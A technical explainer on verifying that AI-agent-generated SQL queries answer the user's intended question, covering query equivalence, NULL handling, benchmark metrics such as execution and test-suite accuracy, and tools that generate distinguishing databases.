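# Verifying that agent-generated database queries mean what the user intended

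## What it means for a query to match what the user asked

Text-to-SQL means translating a question in ordinary language into SQL, the standard language for querying relational databases. AI agents built on large language models now write such queries, run them and give the answers to people who often cannot read SQL. A database system rejects a query with a misspelt column name, but it accepts a well-formed query that answers a different question from the one the user asked. *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026) calls these failures deceptive because the results are plausible enough for the user to act on.

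Checking a query before an agent runs it requires a standard of correctness. The standard computer scientists have developed most fully compares the query with another query. But the user wants the query to match their question, and that kind of match is harder to define.

### A question and two queries

A relational database keeps its data in tables. Each table has named columns, and each row records one thing or event. The schema is the description of the tables: their names, their columns and the type of data in each column. A small shop might have this schema:

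- customers(id, name, type)
- orders(id, customer_id, total, status)

The customer_id of an order is the id of the customer who placed it. Suppose a manager asks an agent, "How many customers placed a completed order over 100?" The agent can bring the tables together with a join, which pairs each row of one table with every row of the other that meets a stated condition. An aggregate function such as COUNT, SUM or AVG then reduces many rows to one value. Here are two candidate queries, a candidate being a query that an AI system has written and nobody has yet checked for meaning:

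```sql
-- Candidate A
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM customers c JOIN orders o ON o.customer_id = c.id
WHERE o.status = 'completed' AND o.total > 100;

-- Candidate B
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT c.id)
FROM customers c JOIN orders o ON o.customer_id = c.id
WHERE o.status = 'completed' AND o.total > 100;
```

A counts the rows of the join, one for each order, while B counts the different customers in it. If the database holds one customer, Ada, with one completed order for 150, both queries return 1. If Ada then has a second completed order, for 200, the join has two rows, so A returns 2 and B still returns 1.

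This fault is an old one. *Time to Move on* (Aref, Libkin and Martens, 2026) gives an example in which Jane places one $1,000 order containing a laptop and a phone. A query joins orders to their items before adding up the order amounts, so it counts her order twice and returns $2,000. Writing SELECT DISTINCT at the top does not help, because the database removes duplicates only after adding the duplicated amounts. It would not fix A either, because A's single output row would still contain a 2.

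### Sets, bags and lists

"The same result" has three possible senses, because SQL results can contain duplicate rows and the order of the rows sometimes matters. Set semantics ignores duplicates and order, bag semantics counts duplicates but ignores order, and list semantics takes both into account. The choice makes no difference for A and B, since each returns a single number.

Whether results are compared as bags or as sets makes a difference when a question asks for names. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* (2026), a theoretical study of query equivalence, includes a pair of queries that list the VIP customers of a shop. One returns each name once, while the other returns a name once for each VIP customer who has it. If two VIP customers are both called Ada, the results differ as bags but agree as sets. On any database with a single customer, the two queries return the same result.

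Checking tools differ in how they treat row order and duplicates. *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation* (An and Rigger, 2026) compares row order only if at least one of the queries has an ORDER BY clause. *SeQLean* (Gadgil, Gupta and Nair, 2026) treats every table and every result as a set. Gadgil, Gupta and Nair justify this because real tables usually have a key that rules out duplicates, and because people mostly regard duplicates as errors. This reasoning is fair for stored tables but weaker for results. The VIP queries read a table with no duplicate rows, yet a headcount taken from the shorter list would still be wrong.

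### Missing values

SQL marks a missing value with NULL. Comparing anything with NULL gives "unknown", a third truth value alongside true and false, so SQL's logic is called three-valued. According to *Comparison Functions and Operators* in the manual for the PostgreSQL database system, 7 = NULL and 7 <> NULL are both unknown, and NULL does not equal NULL. A WHERE clause keeps only the rows for which its condition is true. An order with no recorded total therefore satisfies neither total > 100 nor total <= 100, and the counts of the two groups don't add up to the number of orders.

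Queries that look interchangeable can return different results when the data contains a NULL. Aref and colleagues compare three common ways to find the values in a table R that are absent from a table S, using NOT IN, NOT EXISTS and EXCEPT. When R contains 1 and NULL and S contains only NULL, the NOT IN query returns nothing, the NOT EXISTS query returns both rows, and the EXCEPT query returns just the 1. In the shop's database, an agent might look for customers who have never ordered by selecting those whose id is NOT IN the customer_id column of orders. If even one order has no customer_id, that query returns no customers.

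COUNT(*) counts all rows, whereas COUNT(total) skips rows whose total is NULL, according to Crunchy Data's *Aggregate Functions*, a copy of a page from the PostgreSQL manual. SUM over no rows returns NULL, not zero, which PostgreSQL warns users about. Aref and colleagues report that three-valued and ordinary two-valued logic give the same results on all but one of the queries in TPC-H and TPC-DS, two standard benchmark suites. If NULL handling seldom changes a query's result, ordinary test data will seldom expose the cases where it does.

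### Integrity constraints

An integrity constraint is a rule that every legal database must satisfy. PostgreSQL's *Constraints* describes the common kinds. A primary key is a column, or group of columns, whose values are unique and never NULL. A foreign key requires each value in a column to appear in some row of another table, so that no order refers to a customer who does not exist. A NOT NULL rule forbids missing values, and a CHECK rule imposes a condition such as total > 0. A CHECK rule still counts as satisfied when a NULL makes its condition unknown, and a foreign key normally allows NULL.

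Constraints settle which databases count when someone compares two queries. Suppose that customers.id is a primary key and orders.customer_id is a foreign key that refers to it. Candidate C does without the join:

```sql
-- Candidate C
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id)
FROM orders
WHERE status = 'completed' AND total > 100;
```

With the foreign key, B and C agree on every legal database, since both ignore orders with no customer_id. Without it, a completed order for 150 from a customer 99 who isn't in the customers table makes C return 1 and B return 0. If the shop also declared orders.customer_id unique, so that no customer could have more than one order, A and B would always return the same result, and A would be an odd but correct translation.

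Cases like these are normal, as *VeriEQL* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that over 95% of the query pairs used to test its checker involve integrity constraints. If two queries return different results on a database that violates those constraints, that doesn't show that they would differ on valid data. But many rules that hold in a company's data are missing from its schema. Gadgil and colleagues give the example of a total that always equals quantity times price. A checker that lacks such a rule can report a difference that will never occur in the company's data, and one that assumes a rule the data violate can miss a real difference.

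### Equivalence

Two queries are equivalent if they return the same result on every database that the schema and its constraints allow. An and Rigger write this as Q1(d) = Q2(d) for every database d that satisfies the constraints C. They take "result" to mean what an actual database system returns, so whether two queries are equivalent can depend on the system that runs them. For example, averaging the ages 20 and 21 with AVG gives 20.5 in SQLite, but dividing SUM by COUNT gives 20, because SQLite discards the remainder when it divides whole numbers. MySQL returns 20.5 for both expressions, and SQL Server returns 20 for both.

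A single database on which two queries return different results proves that they are not equivalent. Ada with her two orders is such a counterexample, or distinguishing database, for A and B, and anyone can confirm it by running both queries. Agreement on any number of test databases does not prove equivalence, because the queries could still differ on another. For example, changing > to >= in candidate B changes the result only if some customer has a completed order for exactly 100 and none above it. Random test data could miss that case for a long time.

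No program can take any two SQL queries and always report correctly whether they are equivalent. This follows from the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can tell for every computer program whether it will eventually stop.

1. A finished run of a program fits in a table, with rows that record the contents of the memory at each step.
2. A query can test whether a table is such a record. It looks for the correct starting state, for steps that follow from one another by the program's rules, and for a final step at which the program has stopped.
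3. Let Q1 return a row if the database holds a correct record of a finished run, and nothing otherwise. Let Q2 return nothing on any database.
4. If the program stops, the record of its run is a database on which Q1 and Q2 differ. If it never stops, no finite table records a finished run, and the two queries are equivalent.

A program that decided equivalence would therefore decide halting as well. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved the underlying theorem of logic in 1950, and Chu, Wang and colleagues derive the result for queries from it in a footnote to *Cosette*, their paper on an early automated prover for SQL. Kirst and Larchey-Wendling (2021), in *Trakhtenbrot's Theorem in Coq*, gave a computer-checked proof and showed that a single relation with two columns is enough to make the problem undecidable. Nearly every real schema is at least that complex. *Homomorphism Problems in Graph Databases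 and Automatic Structures* (2025) states the same conclusion for a fragment of SQL.

A program can run two queries on every possible database, smallest first, and will eventually find a difference if there is one. If the queries are equivalent, it will search forever, because no general method can compute from the queries a database size at which it could safely stop. Some working tools therefore check only bounded equivalence, meaning agreement on all databases up to a fixed size, and others accept only part of SQL. Chu and colleagues allow their prover a third verdict, "unknown".

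Query equivalence can be decided with certainty for some restricted parts of SQL. One of these is conjunctive queries, which join tables and select rows by equality, without negation or aggregates. Under set semantics, which ignores duplicate rows, an algorithm can always decide whether two such queries are equivalent, though the worst cases can be slow. The problem is harder under bag semantics, which counts duplicates. *Containment of Conjunctive Queries with Negative Information over Semirings* (2026) lists as a long-standing open problem whether any algorithm can decide if one conjunctive query's result always lies within another's under bag semantics. Equivalence is easier than containment in this setting, and *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* proves that, for conjunctive queries that mix DISTINCT with ordinary counting, the search for a difference can stop at a computable size.

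### Agreement with a query and agreement with an intention

Ada's two orders prove that A and B differ, but not that B is right. That judgement came from reading the English question, which leaves many details open, such as whether the total includes tax or whether two completed orders for 60 each would qualify. Each interpretation needs a different SQL query. A perfect equivalence checker could distinguish all these queries but could not determine which one the user meant.

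Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap". In his example, a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 might mean keeping one copy of each number, which leaves 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that occurs twice, which leaves 1, 3, 4. He separates specification, which states what a program should do, from verification, which checks that the program does it. Equivalence checking is a form of verification. It can be extremely strong, but it needs a second query as its specification, and Lahiri argues that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct, because the intention is theirs.

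A correct result today is weaker evidence that a query matches what the user asked than either kind of agreement. *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a January sales report with two possible definitions. One subtracts a refund from the month in which it was issued, and the other subtracts it from the month of the sale. Both give the same January figure until a customer returns something, so until then a query written for the wrong definition appears correct.

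### What a checker has to work with

How much anyone can establish about a candidate depends on what there is to compare it with.

The best case is having a trusted reference query that people have accepted as the right translation of the question. Text-to-SQL benchmarks supply such queries, called gold queries. *Bound to be Complete* (2026) points out that equivalence checkers could score systems against these queries, but most benchmarks use execution accuracy, which compares results on one fixed database. A recurring report that a finance department has approved can also serve as the reference when an agent writes a new version of it.

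Rewrites and migrations are clearer cases still, because the new query only has to mean the same thing as the original, whatever the original's author intended. Language models do not always preserve that meaning. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* cites an industrial study in which roughly a third of more than 3,100 rewrites proposed by language models returned different results from the production queries they were meant to replace. In a benchmark of translations from one database system's SQL to another's, An and Rigger found that 8.4% of the translated queries failed to account for differences in meaning between the systems, and that 19.6% contained execution errors.

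A reference query allows every kind of equivalence check: running both queries on test databases, trying to generate a database on which their results differ, using a solver to search all small databases for a difference, or attempting to prove the queries equivalent. An approved written definition can replace the reference query if someone has made it executable. In both cases, the verdict is only as reliable as the approval, which Zhu and colleagues treat as a premise that must be trusted and that agreement between two programs cannot establish.

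Often there is no reference query, but there are several candidates, or an agent can easily produce them by asking a model for another translation. The same methods apply, but they support weaker conclusions. A distinguishing database proves that at least one candidate is wrong without showing which, though the agent can use it to ask the user a concrete question. Gadgil and colleagues count equivalence as strong evidence that both candidates are right, since two wrong translations would have to be wrong in exactly the same way. To make such a shared error less likely, they prompt for one query that runs fast and one that is easy to understand. Their argument is good for slips like the missing DISTINCT in candidate A, but less convincing for misreadings of the question, because a model that takes "over 100" to mean the sum of a customer's orders may well do so twice.

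For a one-off question to an agent, there may be only the question, the schema and a single candidate, so equivalence checking has no second query to compare the candidate with. Alrashed and colleagues study verifiers that accept or reject a query without any reference. One of their methods translates the query back into English and compares the result with the original question. Another has a language model invent a small database and work out from the question what the answer should be, then runs the candidate on that database. Ada's two orders would expose candidate A if the model reads the question as the manager meant it and gets 1. If the model misreads the question or miscounts, the check can reject a correct query or accept a wrong one.

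## Comparing results on test databases

If people have approved a reference query, the simplest way to check a candidate is to run both on the same database and compare the results. Text-to-SQL benchmarks score systems this way. A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions, each with a database and a reference query. Two of the best known are Spider, released in 2018 with 200 databases, and BIRD, released in 2023 with 95.

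*Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (2023), the paper that introduced BIRD, defines execution accuracy as the proportion of questions for which the candidate and the reference return identical results. For N questions,

execution accuracy = (m1 + m2 + ... + mN) / N

where each m is 1 if the two results match and 0 if they don't.

Suppose the shop has approved candidate B as its reference query. If Ada has only one order in the test database, candidate A returns the same count as B, and execution accuracy marks A correct. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) reports a similar real case in which a generated query lacked a necessary DISTINCT but passed because the benchmark's database happened to contain no duplicate values.

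*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such accidents happen on Spider. It altered reference queries and kept the alterations that changed the result on at least one of a larger set of databases. About 7% of these altered queries still returned the original result on Spider's own databases. The paper also found 688 pairs of different questions whose reference queries return the same result on Spider's databases. On the larger set, all but 0.44% of those pairs returned different results. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) used a solver to look for differences between queries and found the same weakness in BIRD.

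An older alternative compares the queries themselves and needs no database. Exact string match requires identical text. Spider's original metric, exact set match, splits each query into clauses such as SELECT, WHERE and GROUP BY and compares them one by one, so the order of conditions doesn't matter. It still rejects a correct query with a different structure, and *From Benchmarks to Production* (2026) gives the example of a subquery rewritten as a join. In the shop example, exact set match would reject candidate C, although it is equivalent to B. Spider's version also ignored constants, so it treated total > 100 and total > 5 as the same.

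### What counts as the same result

Comparing results sounds mechanical, but someone has to decide which differences matter, and each decision hides some errors.

BIRD's official script turns both results into sets, so it cannot detect duplicate rows. If the manager asks for the customers' ids instead of a count, a candidate that omits DISTINCT repeats Ada's id but passes on every possible database, so better test data would not help. *ModularSQL* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) rescored published BIRD results on 1,532 questions with duplicates counted. The scores of three language models in one text-to-SQL system fell by 5.8 to 6.8 percentage points, and those of two older systems fell by 5.2 and 3.4. Part of the drop may come from errors in the reference queries, since their writers had no reason to get duplicates right for a benchmark that ignores them.

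Sets also discard row order, so a list of customers from lowest to highest spending would pass in place of one from highest to lowest. *UniQL* (2026), a benchmark that carries BIRD's questions over to 16 SQL dialects, compares results as lists when a query has an ORDER BY clause and as bags otherwise. This catches both the reversed ranking and the repeated id, though it can reject a correct query if tied rows come back in a different order.

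According to *SIRIUS-SQL* (2026), the benchmarks also differ on column order, which must match the reference result in BIRD but not in Spider. An otherwise correct query therefore fails in BIRD if it puts a customer's total before their name and the reference puts the name first. Ignoring column order, as Spider does, can hide a worse fault. If the shop has 40 completed orders and 3 cancelled ones, a candidate that confuses the two statuses returns 3 and 40 instead of 40 and 3, and still passes.

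Extra columns raise a similar problem. *Spider 2.0* (2024), a benchmark built from business databases and projects, ignores columns that aren't essential to the answer, because many questions don't specify which columns to return. This is sensible when someone asks for the oldest person and gets a name and an age. But a candidate that returned the counts for both A and B would also pass, and the manager would have to guess which number to use.

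Ties cause problems whichever comparison rule a benchmark uses. To find the customer with the largest order, one query might sort the orders and keep the first row with LIMIT 1, while another keeps every row whose total equals the maximum. If two customers tie, the first query returns one of them arbitrarily and the second returns both. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) finds this ambiguity in a BIRD question about the country with the smallest population and accepts both kinds of query as correct.

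Pourreza and Rafiei (2023), in *Evaluating Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Models and Benchmarks*, counted 255 reference queries in BIRD's development set, 16% of the total, that use LIMIT 1 where rows could tie. They also rewrote Spider's reference queries to return all tied rows and repaired some ambiguous groupings. The rewritten queries scored 92.3% against the originals, so a system could lose almost eight points through choices the questions leave open. The score would probably have been lower if the test data had contained more ties. For example, one Spider question asks for the stadium with the highest average attendance, and a query that uses MAX returns the same result on the test data as one that uses LIMIT 1. If a user wants every stadium tied for first, comparing those results won't reveal that the LIMIT 1 query is wrong.

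Smaller technical differences, such as rounding in the last decimal place, can also make correct results look unequal. An agent that checks a query before running it can be stricter than a benchmark about all these differences, because a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a lower leaderboard ranking. *UniQL*'s rule is a reasonable default, with ties left for a person to settle.

### Building a test suite from near misses

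When Ada has only one order, better comparison rules cannot show whether candidate A is correct, so the check needs other data. Running every candidate on thousands of random databases would be slow, so Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, generate many databases once and keep the few that expose likely mistakes. They cannot know in advance which mistakes a model will make, so they introduce errors into the reference query and look for databases on which the altered query returns a different result from the original.

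1. **Make near misses.** Change one thing in the reference at a time. A number becomes a random number or one just above or below it. A string becomes another string, a part of itself or a longer version. A comparison operator or column name gives way to another, or a piece of the query disappears. Discard any variant that does not run.
2. **Generate random databases.** Fill the tables in an order that respects the foreign keys, so that every order can refer to an existing customer. Other values are random numbers and strings, mixed with constants from the reference and values close to them.
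3. **Keep the useful databases.** Start with an empty suite. Add a database only if it separates the reference from a near miss that no database in the suite has separated so far.
4. **Score the candidate.** Run it and the reference on every database in the suite. The candidate passes if the results match on all of them.

Test-suite accuracy is the share of candidates that pass. With B as the reference, four of its near misses might be:

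- N1 drops DISTINCT and so counts orders, as candidate A does.
- N2 changes > to >=.
- N3 changes 100 to 101.
- N4 drops the condition on status.

The table shows what each query returns on four small databases, in the order in which a generator might produce them.

| Database | B | N1 | N2 | N3 | N4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1: Ada has a completed order for 150 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Discard |
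| D2: Ada has completed orders for 150 and 200; Ben has a pending order for 250 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Keep, separates N1 and N4 |
| D3: Ada has completed orders for 120 and 300 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Discard, D2 already separates N1 |
| D4: Ada has a completed order for 100; Ben has one for 101 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Keep, separates N2 and N3 |

Together, D2 and D4 distinguish B from all four near misses. Candidate A fails because it returns 2 on D2, where B returns 1. Candidate C returns 1 on both databases and passes, although exact set match would have rejected it. Randomly generated databases are usually larger, and a single one can rule out many near misses.

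### The 2020 evaluation

Zhong and colleagues built test suites for the 1,034 questions in Spider's development set, which use 20 schemas. Each reference query had an average of 94 near misses. They generated 1,000 random databases per schema and kept an average of 42 per question, which took about a week on 16 processors. Spider's own databases failed to separate 5% of the near misses from their references. With the selected databases, fewer than 1% were still not separated, and most of those turned out to mean the same as the reference.

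They then scored the output of 21 systems submitted to the Spider leaderboard. The official metric at the time was exact set match, which mainly erred by rejecting correct queries. Measured against the suites, its false rejection rate was 2.5% on average and 8.1% for the worst-affected system. It undervalued one system with 61% accuracy by 8 points and favoured five less accurate ones. Comparing results on Spider's single databases instead wrongly accepted 6.5% of queries on average and 11% on the hardest questions.

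All these rates depend on the suites' verdicts being correct. To check this, Zhong and colleagues examined by hand a random sample of 100 queries that the suites had accepted and exact set match had rejected. They judged all 100 equivalent to their references. This is good evidence that exact set match was wrong in such cases, but weaker evidence about queries that both methods accepted, where a shared error would have gone unnoticed.

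The experiment was also more lenient than a check on a live query should be. Spider's metric ignored constants, so to make the comparison fair, the researchers substituted the reference's constants into the candidate and accepted it if any arrangement passed. A candidate with total > 5 could therefore pass when the reference had total > 100. An agent has to test the candidate with its own constants, since a wrong threshold gives the user a wrong answer.

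Liu and colleagues report that the Spider leaderboard adopted test-suite accuracy as its official metric later in 2020.

### Why passing is only an upper bound

Except in cases like LIMIT 1 where SQL does not fully determine the result, a query equivalent to the reference passes on every test database. A query that is not equivalent may pass too, so the pass rate can exceed the share of candidates that are equivalent to their references but cannot fall below it. Adding databases can only lower the pass rate towards that share.

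The test suite is most likely to miss errors that add something to the reference. Suppose a model adds the condition `c.type <> 'test'` to B to leave out test accounts. Near misses come from changing or removing parts of B, and B does not mention the customer's type, so nothing leads the generator to put the word "test" in that column. Random strings will hardly ever produce it. The candidate would pass the suite and then, if the manager wanted everyone included, undercount customers in the shop's own data.

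Zhong and colleagues found an error of this sort when they tested their method on WikiSQL, an older benchmark with simpler questions. Among about 200,000 queries from eight models, they found one that the suite had wrongly accepted. The query selected the maximum of a column but added a condition that the column's value exceed 10, and no database in the suite had a maximum of 10 or less. One known miss in about 200,000 is impressive, but WikiSQL queries read a single table and offer few opportunities for such additions. Generators that examine the candidate query as well as the reference can create databases that test the added conditions.

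Other differences appear only through a rare coincidence. To separate "younger than the average dog" from "no older than the average dog", a database must contain a dog of exactly the average age. Requiring a group to have more than 5,000 rows gives a different result from requiring more than 4,999 only when some group has exactly 5,000. Long queries are also hard to test, because changing one condition makes a difference only if a random row satisfies all the others. Some queries in ATIS, a collection of questions about air travel, have up to 24 conditions, and Zhong and colleagues estimated that their suites could reliably evaluate only 76% of the ATIS queries.

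The paper's generator also omits missing values, filling columns with numbers and strings but no NULLs. The paper's examples of equivalent queries include COUNT(*) paired with COUNT(state), and EXCEPT paired with NOT IN, but the queries in each pair can return different results when the data contains a NULL. A test suite for real business data should include NULLs wherever the schema allows them.

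The bound also covers only agreement with the reference, whereas users want a correct answer to their question. Liu and colleagues had two SQL experts judge two models' answers on Spider-Realistic, a 508-question variant of Spider, without showing the experts the suite's verdicts. Of the answers the suite accepted, the experts judged 17.7% wrong for one model and 15.1% for the other. This doesn't contradict the 100 correct verdicts of 2020, which were about equivalence to the reference. If the experts were right, each of these answers either differed from the reference in a way the suite didn't detect or agreed with a reference that was wrong.

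More surprisingly, the experts found only about 37% of the rejected answers wrong. An audit by an AI model attributed most of the other rejections to vague questions, unrealistic test data or suspected faults in the references. Random data can break obvious rules. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a basketball database has a column that records whether team A won, and the generator may create a game that team A loses despite having the higher score. Two queries that would give the same results for every real game then give different results. A failed suite is a good reason to inspect the database that caused the failure, but it doesn't show whether the user would have been misled.

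### When an agent can use a suite

An agent can use a test suite to check a query before running it only if an approved reference exists. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) points out that new user questions come without one.

If the approved query answers exactly the user's question and still runs, the agent can run it instead of the candidate. A suite of test databases is worth building for rewrites and migrations, where the agent has to replace the approved query. In a large migration, *UniQL* translated 1,534 BIRD queries into 15 other varieties of SQL. It accepted a translation automatically only if the translation returned the same result as the original, and sent uncertain cases to people. Each comparison used one database, so a suite would improve the check.

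Most of the work is in building the test suites. Once the suites for Spider existed, running all 1,034 reference queries on them took 75 minutes on one processor, or about four seconds per query. Running the same queries on the original databases took 1.2 minutes in total. The test data is artificial, so the agent can do all this without accessing production data.

Before anyone relies on its agent, a company with approved queries for a set of questions can also use suites of test databases to estimate how often the agent writes incorrect queries. That error rate helps the company decide how much to trust the agent, but the manager can't use it to determine whether a particular new query is wrong.

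## Generating a database on which two queries differ

A test suite built only from the reference query can miss an error that the candidate adds, such as the extra condition that leaves out test accounts:

```sql
-- Candidate D
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT c.id)
FROM customers c JOIN orders o ON o.customer_id = c.id
WHERE o.status = 'completed' AND o.total > 100
  AND c.type <> 'test';
```

Anyone who reads B and D side by side can tell what data would make their results differ. Several programs use the same principle to build small databases for a particular pair of queries, then run both queries on them and compare the results.

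### Building one by hand

B and D differ only in the condition on the customer's type, so the database needs a customer who fails that condition. The customer must also have a completed order over 100, because without one both queries return 0 whatever the type. The rows have to obey the schema's constraints too, so the order must refer to a customer who exists. One row in each table is enough:

| Table | Row |
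|---|---|
| customers | id 1, name Ada, type test |
| orders | id 1, customer_id 1, total 101, status completed |

B returns 1 and D returns 0. The queries also differ if Ada's type is NULL, because comparing NULL with 'test' gives "unknown" and D drops the row. D therefore excludes customers with no recorded type as well as test accounts, which is probably more than anyone intended.

Extra rows can hide a difference between two queries. If the queries returned the largest total instead of a count, an ordinary customer's order for 500 would make both return 500, and Ada's order would no longer make their results differ.

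Automatic generators follow the same reasoning but vary in how much of SQL their developers have to describe in logic. XData and ParSEval encode much of it and use a solver to find the values, while SQLWitness encodes very little and tries many small databases instead.

### Solving for rows that expose a mistake

*Data Generation for Testing and Grading SQL Queries* (Chandra, Chawda and colleagues, 2014) describes XData, a tool developed at IIT Bombay for testing queries and grading students' SQL. Like the test suites of Zhong and colleagues, XData aims to distinguish a correct query from similar but incorrect ones. It works out what data would reveal each kind of mistake, without generating the incorrect queries or random data.

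XData represents each row as a set of unknown values. It turns the query's conditions and the schema's keys into constraints on those unknowns and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions or reports that none exist. The first database it generates makes the query return at least one row, and each later one targets a particular kind of mistake.

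For a comparison such as total > 100, XData generates three databases, one with a total above 100, one with a total below 100 and one with a total of exactly 100. Each of the six comparison operators (=, <>, <, >, <= and >=) gives a different pattern of true and false across the three, so replacing one operator with another changes the result on at least one database. The query's other conditions must hold in all three. For example, if the query counts only orders that are not pending, both versions would return 0 for a pending order. Any alternatives joined to the comparison by OR must be false, because a true one would let the row through whatever its total.

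For an aggregate function, XData generates three rows, two with the same value and one with a different value. If the values are 5, 5 and 7, COUNT returns 3 and COUNT(DISTINCT) returns 2, while SUM returns 17 and SUM(DISTINCT) returns 12. The equivalent in the shop is one customer with two qualifying orders and another with one. A then returns 3 and B returns 2.

Chandra and colleagues tried the generated databases on assignments from a database course. On every question, these databases caught more errors than either the sample databases supplied with the course's textbook or the teaching assistants who had graded the work by hand. Graders can easily miss a misplaced condition in a query with an outer join, because the query still looks much like the correct one. An outer join keeps rows that have no partner in the other table, but if a student moves a condition on a department's budget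 from inside the join to the end of the query, courses without a matching department disappear from the result.

XData considers only one mistake at a time. Chandra and colleagues expect its databases to catch most queries with several mistakes, but do not guarantee it. The list of targeted mistakes includes extra join conditions and extra grouping columns, but not an extra filter like the one in D. Generating data from the candidate as well as the reference would cover that filter, because `c.type <> 'test'` would then be among the comparisons to vary. Correct queries written in different ways also have different near misses. *Edit Based Grading of SQL Queries* (2019), which builds on XData to award partial marks, lets instructors supply several correct queries for one question and generates data from them.

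The more serious limit is the amount of SQL that XData's developers had to encode. The 2014 version handled subqueries only one level deep and no numeric functions beyond simple arithmetic. Its solver did not support text, so the developers wrote a separate one for strings. Language models today often write queries that exceed these limits.

### Covering the branches of a query plan

A list of likely mistakes can miss those that nobody guessed. *ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from the query's logical plan, a tree of operations, such as filters, joins and groupings, that rows pass through on their way from the tables to the result. Software testers try to make a program take every branch in its code at least once, and the paper's tool, also called ParSEval, does the same for a plan.

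1. **List the branches.** A positive branch is a case in which an operation produces output, such as a row that passes a filter or two rows that join. A negative branch is a case in which it doesn't, such as a row that fails the filter or has no partner. Operations that remove duplicates or form groups also need repeated values and more than one group.
2. **Choose a target.** Take the largest untried set of negative branches that no saved database covers yet.
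3. **Solve for the data.** Start with one row of unknown values per table. Pass the solver the chosen negative branches, all the positive branches and the schema's constraints. If no solution exists, add a row to each table and try again, up to a limit.
4. **Save the database.** If the solver finds values, fill in the tables and mark the branches as covered. If it doesn't, try another set of branches.
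5. **Run the queries.** Once the saved databases cover the branches, run both queries on all of them.

One row per table can't work for candidate B, because a single order cannot both pass and fail the filter. With three rows per table, Ada can have two completed orders over 100, while Ben has only one order, for 50, so he has no qualifying order to join. Because Ada's customer id repeats, A returns 2 on this database and B returns 1.

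Symbolic formulas grow quickly when a query groups or sorts rows, because even a few rows can be grouped in many ways. ParSEval therefore guesses some values before it calls the solver, for example by deciding which rows belong to the same group. If a guess fails, it goes back to the full formula. On 1,534 pairs of BIRD queries, guessing raised the share that the tool could handle from 49% to 98% and cut timeouts from 222 to 30.

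ParSEval handled between 92.69% and 98.44% of the query pairs in each of four collections. On BIRD, it averaged 7.62 seconds per pair, about 21 times faster than the random generator of Zhong and colleagues. It finished 90% of the BIRD pairs within 4.4 seconds. Chen and colleagues labelled the BIRD pairs by hand and judged 979 inequivalent. ParSEval found a distinguishing database for 91.01% of these, compared with 76.30% for the random generator. Both tools used the reference and candidate queries to generate data.

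ParSEval separated 58% of the BIRD pairs when it used both positive and negative branches, and 48% with positive branches alone. Covering different combinations of branches, rather than each branch at least once, separated no more pairs and took almost three times as long.

The 2025 version of ParSEval failed on nine pairs because it did not vary the number of NULLs (missing values) in a column, so it could not distinguish COUNT(bond_id) from COUNT(bond_type). Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) use a similar difference as the main example in a demonstration paper also titled *ParSEval*. The reference query counts the schools in a county with COUNT(School), which skips rows with no school name, while the candidate uses COUNT(CDSCode), which counts school codes. The generated database lists three schools in Amador County, one without a name, so the reference returns 2 and the candidate returns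 3. If the user tells the tool that every school has a name, the two queries return the same count.

### Trying small databases on the real system

Both XData and ParSEval need their developers to model SQL's operations, and each database product adds functions and rules of its own. SQLWitness, by An and Rigger, avoids most of that work by generating small random databases from carefully chosen values and running both queries on the product that will execute them. Software testers call this kind of biased random search fuzzing.

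SQLWitness keeps a small pool of values for each data type, starting with NULL and two arbitrary values, such as 0 and 1 for whole numbers. Two values are enough to make a comparison between columns true or false, and NULL makes it unknown. SQLWitness then adds the constants that appear in the two queries. For each number, it also adds the numbers just below and above, so `total > 100` contributes 99, 100 and 101. It adds text exactly as written. For B and D, the text pool therefore contains both "completed" and "test", which random string generation would almost never produce.

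A constant from one query can also expose a fault in the other. In one pair from the evaluation, one query selected dates from 2013 by checking that the first four characters were '2013', and the other did so by requiring the text to lie between '201301' and '201312'. The string '2013' passes the first test but fails the second because it sorts before '201301'. SQLWitness found this difference because '2013' was already in its pool.

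Like the generator of Zhong and colleagues, SQLWitness fills the tables in an order that respects the foreign keys. It removes NULL from the value pools for primary keys, never repeats a value in a unique column and discards values that break a simple CHECK rule. It gives each table a random number of rows, up to a limit that starts at one and grows with every round. SQLWitness also declares all the constraints when it creates the tables, so the database system rejects any row that still violates one.

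**Coverage.** If the two queries return the same results, SQLWitness has to decide whether to continue. It evaluates the conditions from both queries on every combination of rows and records whether each has been true, false or unknown. A and B share three conditions, one that joins the tables and two that filter orders, so there are at most nine outcomes. A new outcome suggests that there is more to explore. SQLWitness raises the row limit faster after rounds that produce no new outcomes.

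**Stopping.** After k rounds in a row without a new outcome, An and Rigger estimate the probability that the next round will produce one as

p(k) = 1 / (k + 2)

and reset k to zero whenever a new outcome appears. SQLWitness stops when p falls below a threshold, which they set at 0.05. At k = 18 the estimate is exactly 0.05, so the search ends after 19 unproductive rounds and reports the pair as potentially equivalent. The estimate concerns new outcomes of the conditions, though, not differences between the queries. It should not be read as a 5% risk that the queries differ.

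Candidates A and B, for example, return different results only if some customer has two qualifying orders, and every outcome of their conditions may appear before such a customer does. If totals are whole numbers, their pool contains six values (0, 1, 99, 100, 101 and NULL), of which only 101 is over 100. The text pool has four values, one of which is "completed". A random order therefore has a 1 in 24 chance of qualifying, and two given orders have a 1 in 576 chance of both qualifying, without requiring that they belong to the same customer. Larger tables make such a customer more likely, but a single run could still miss the difference.

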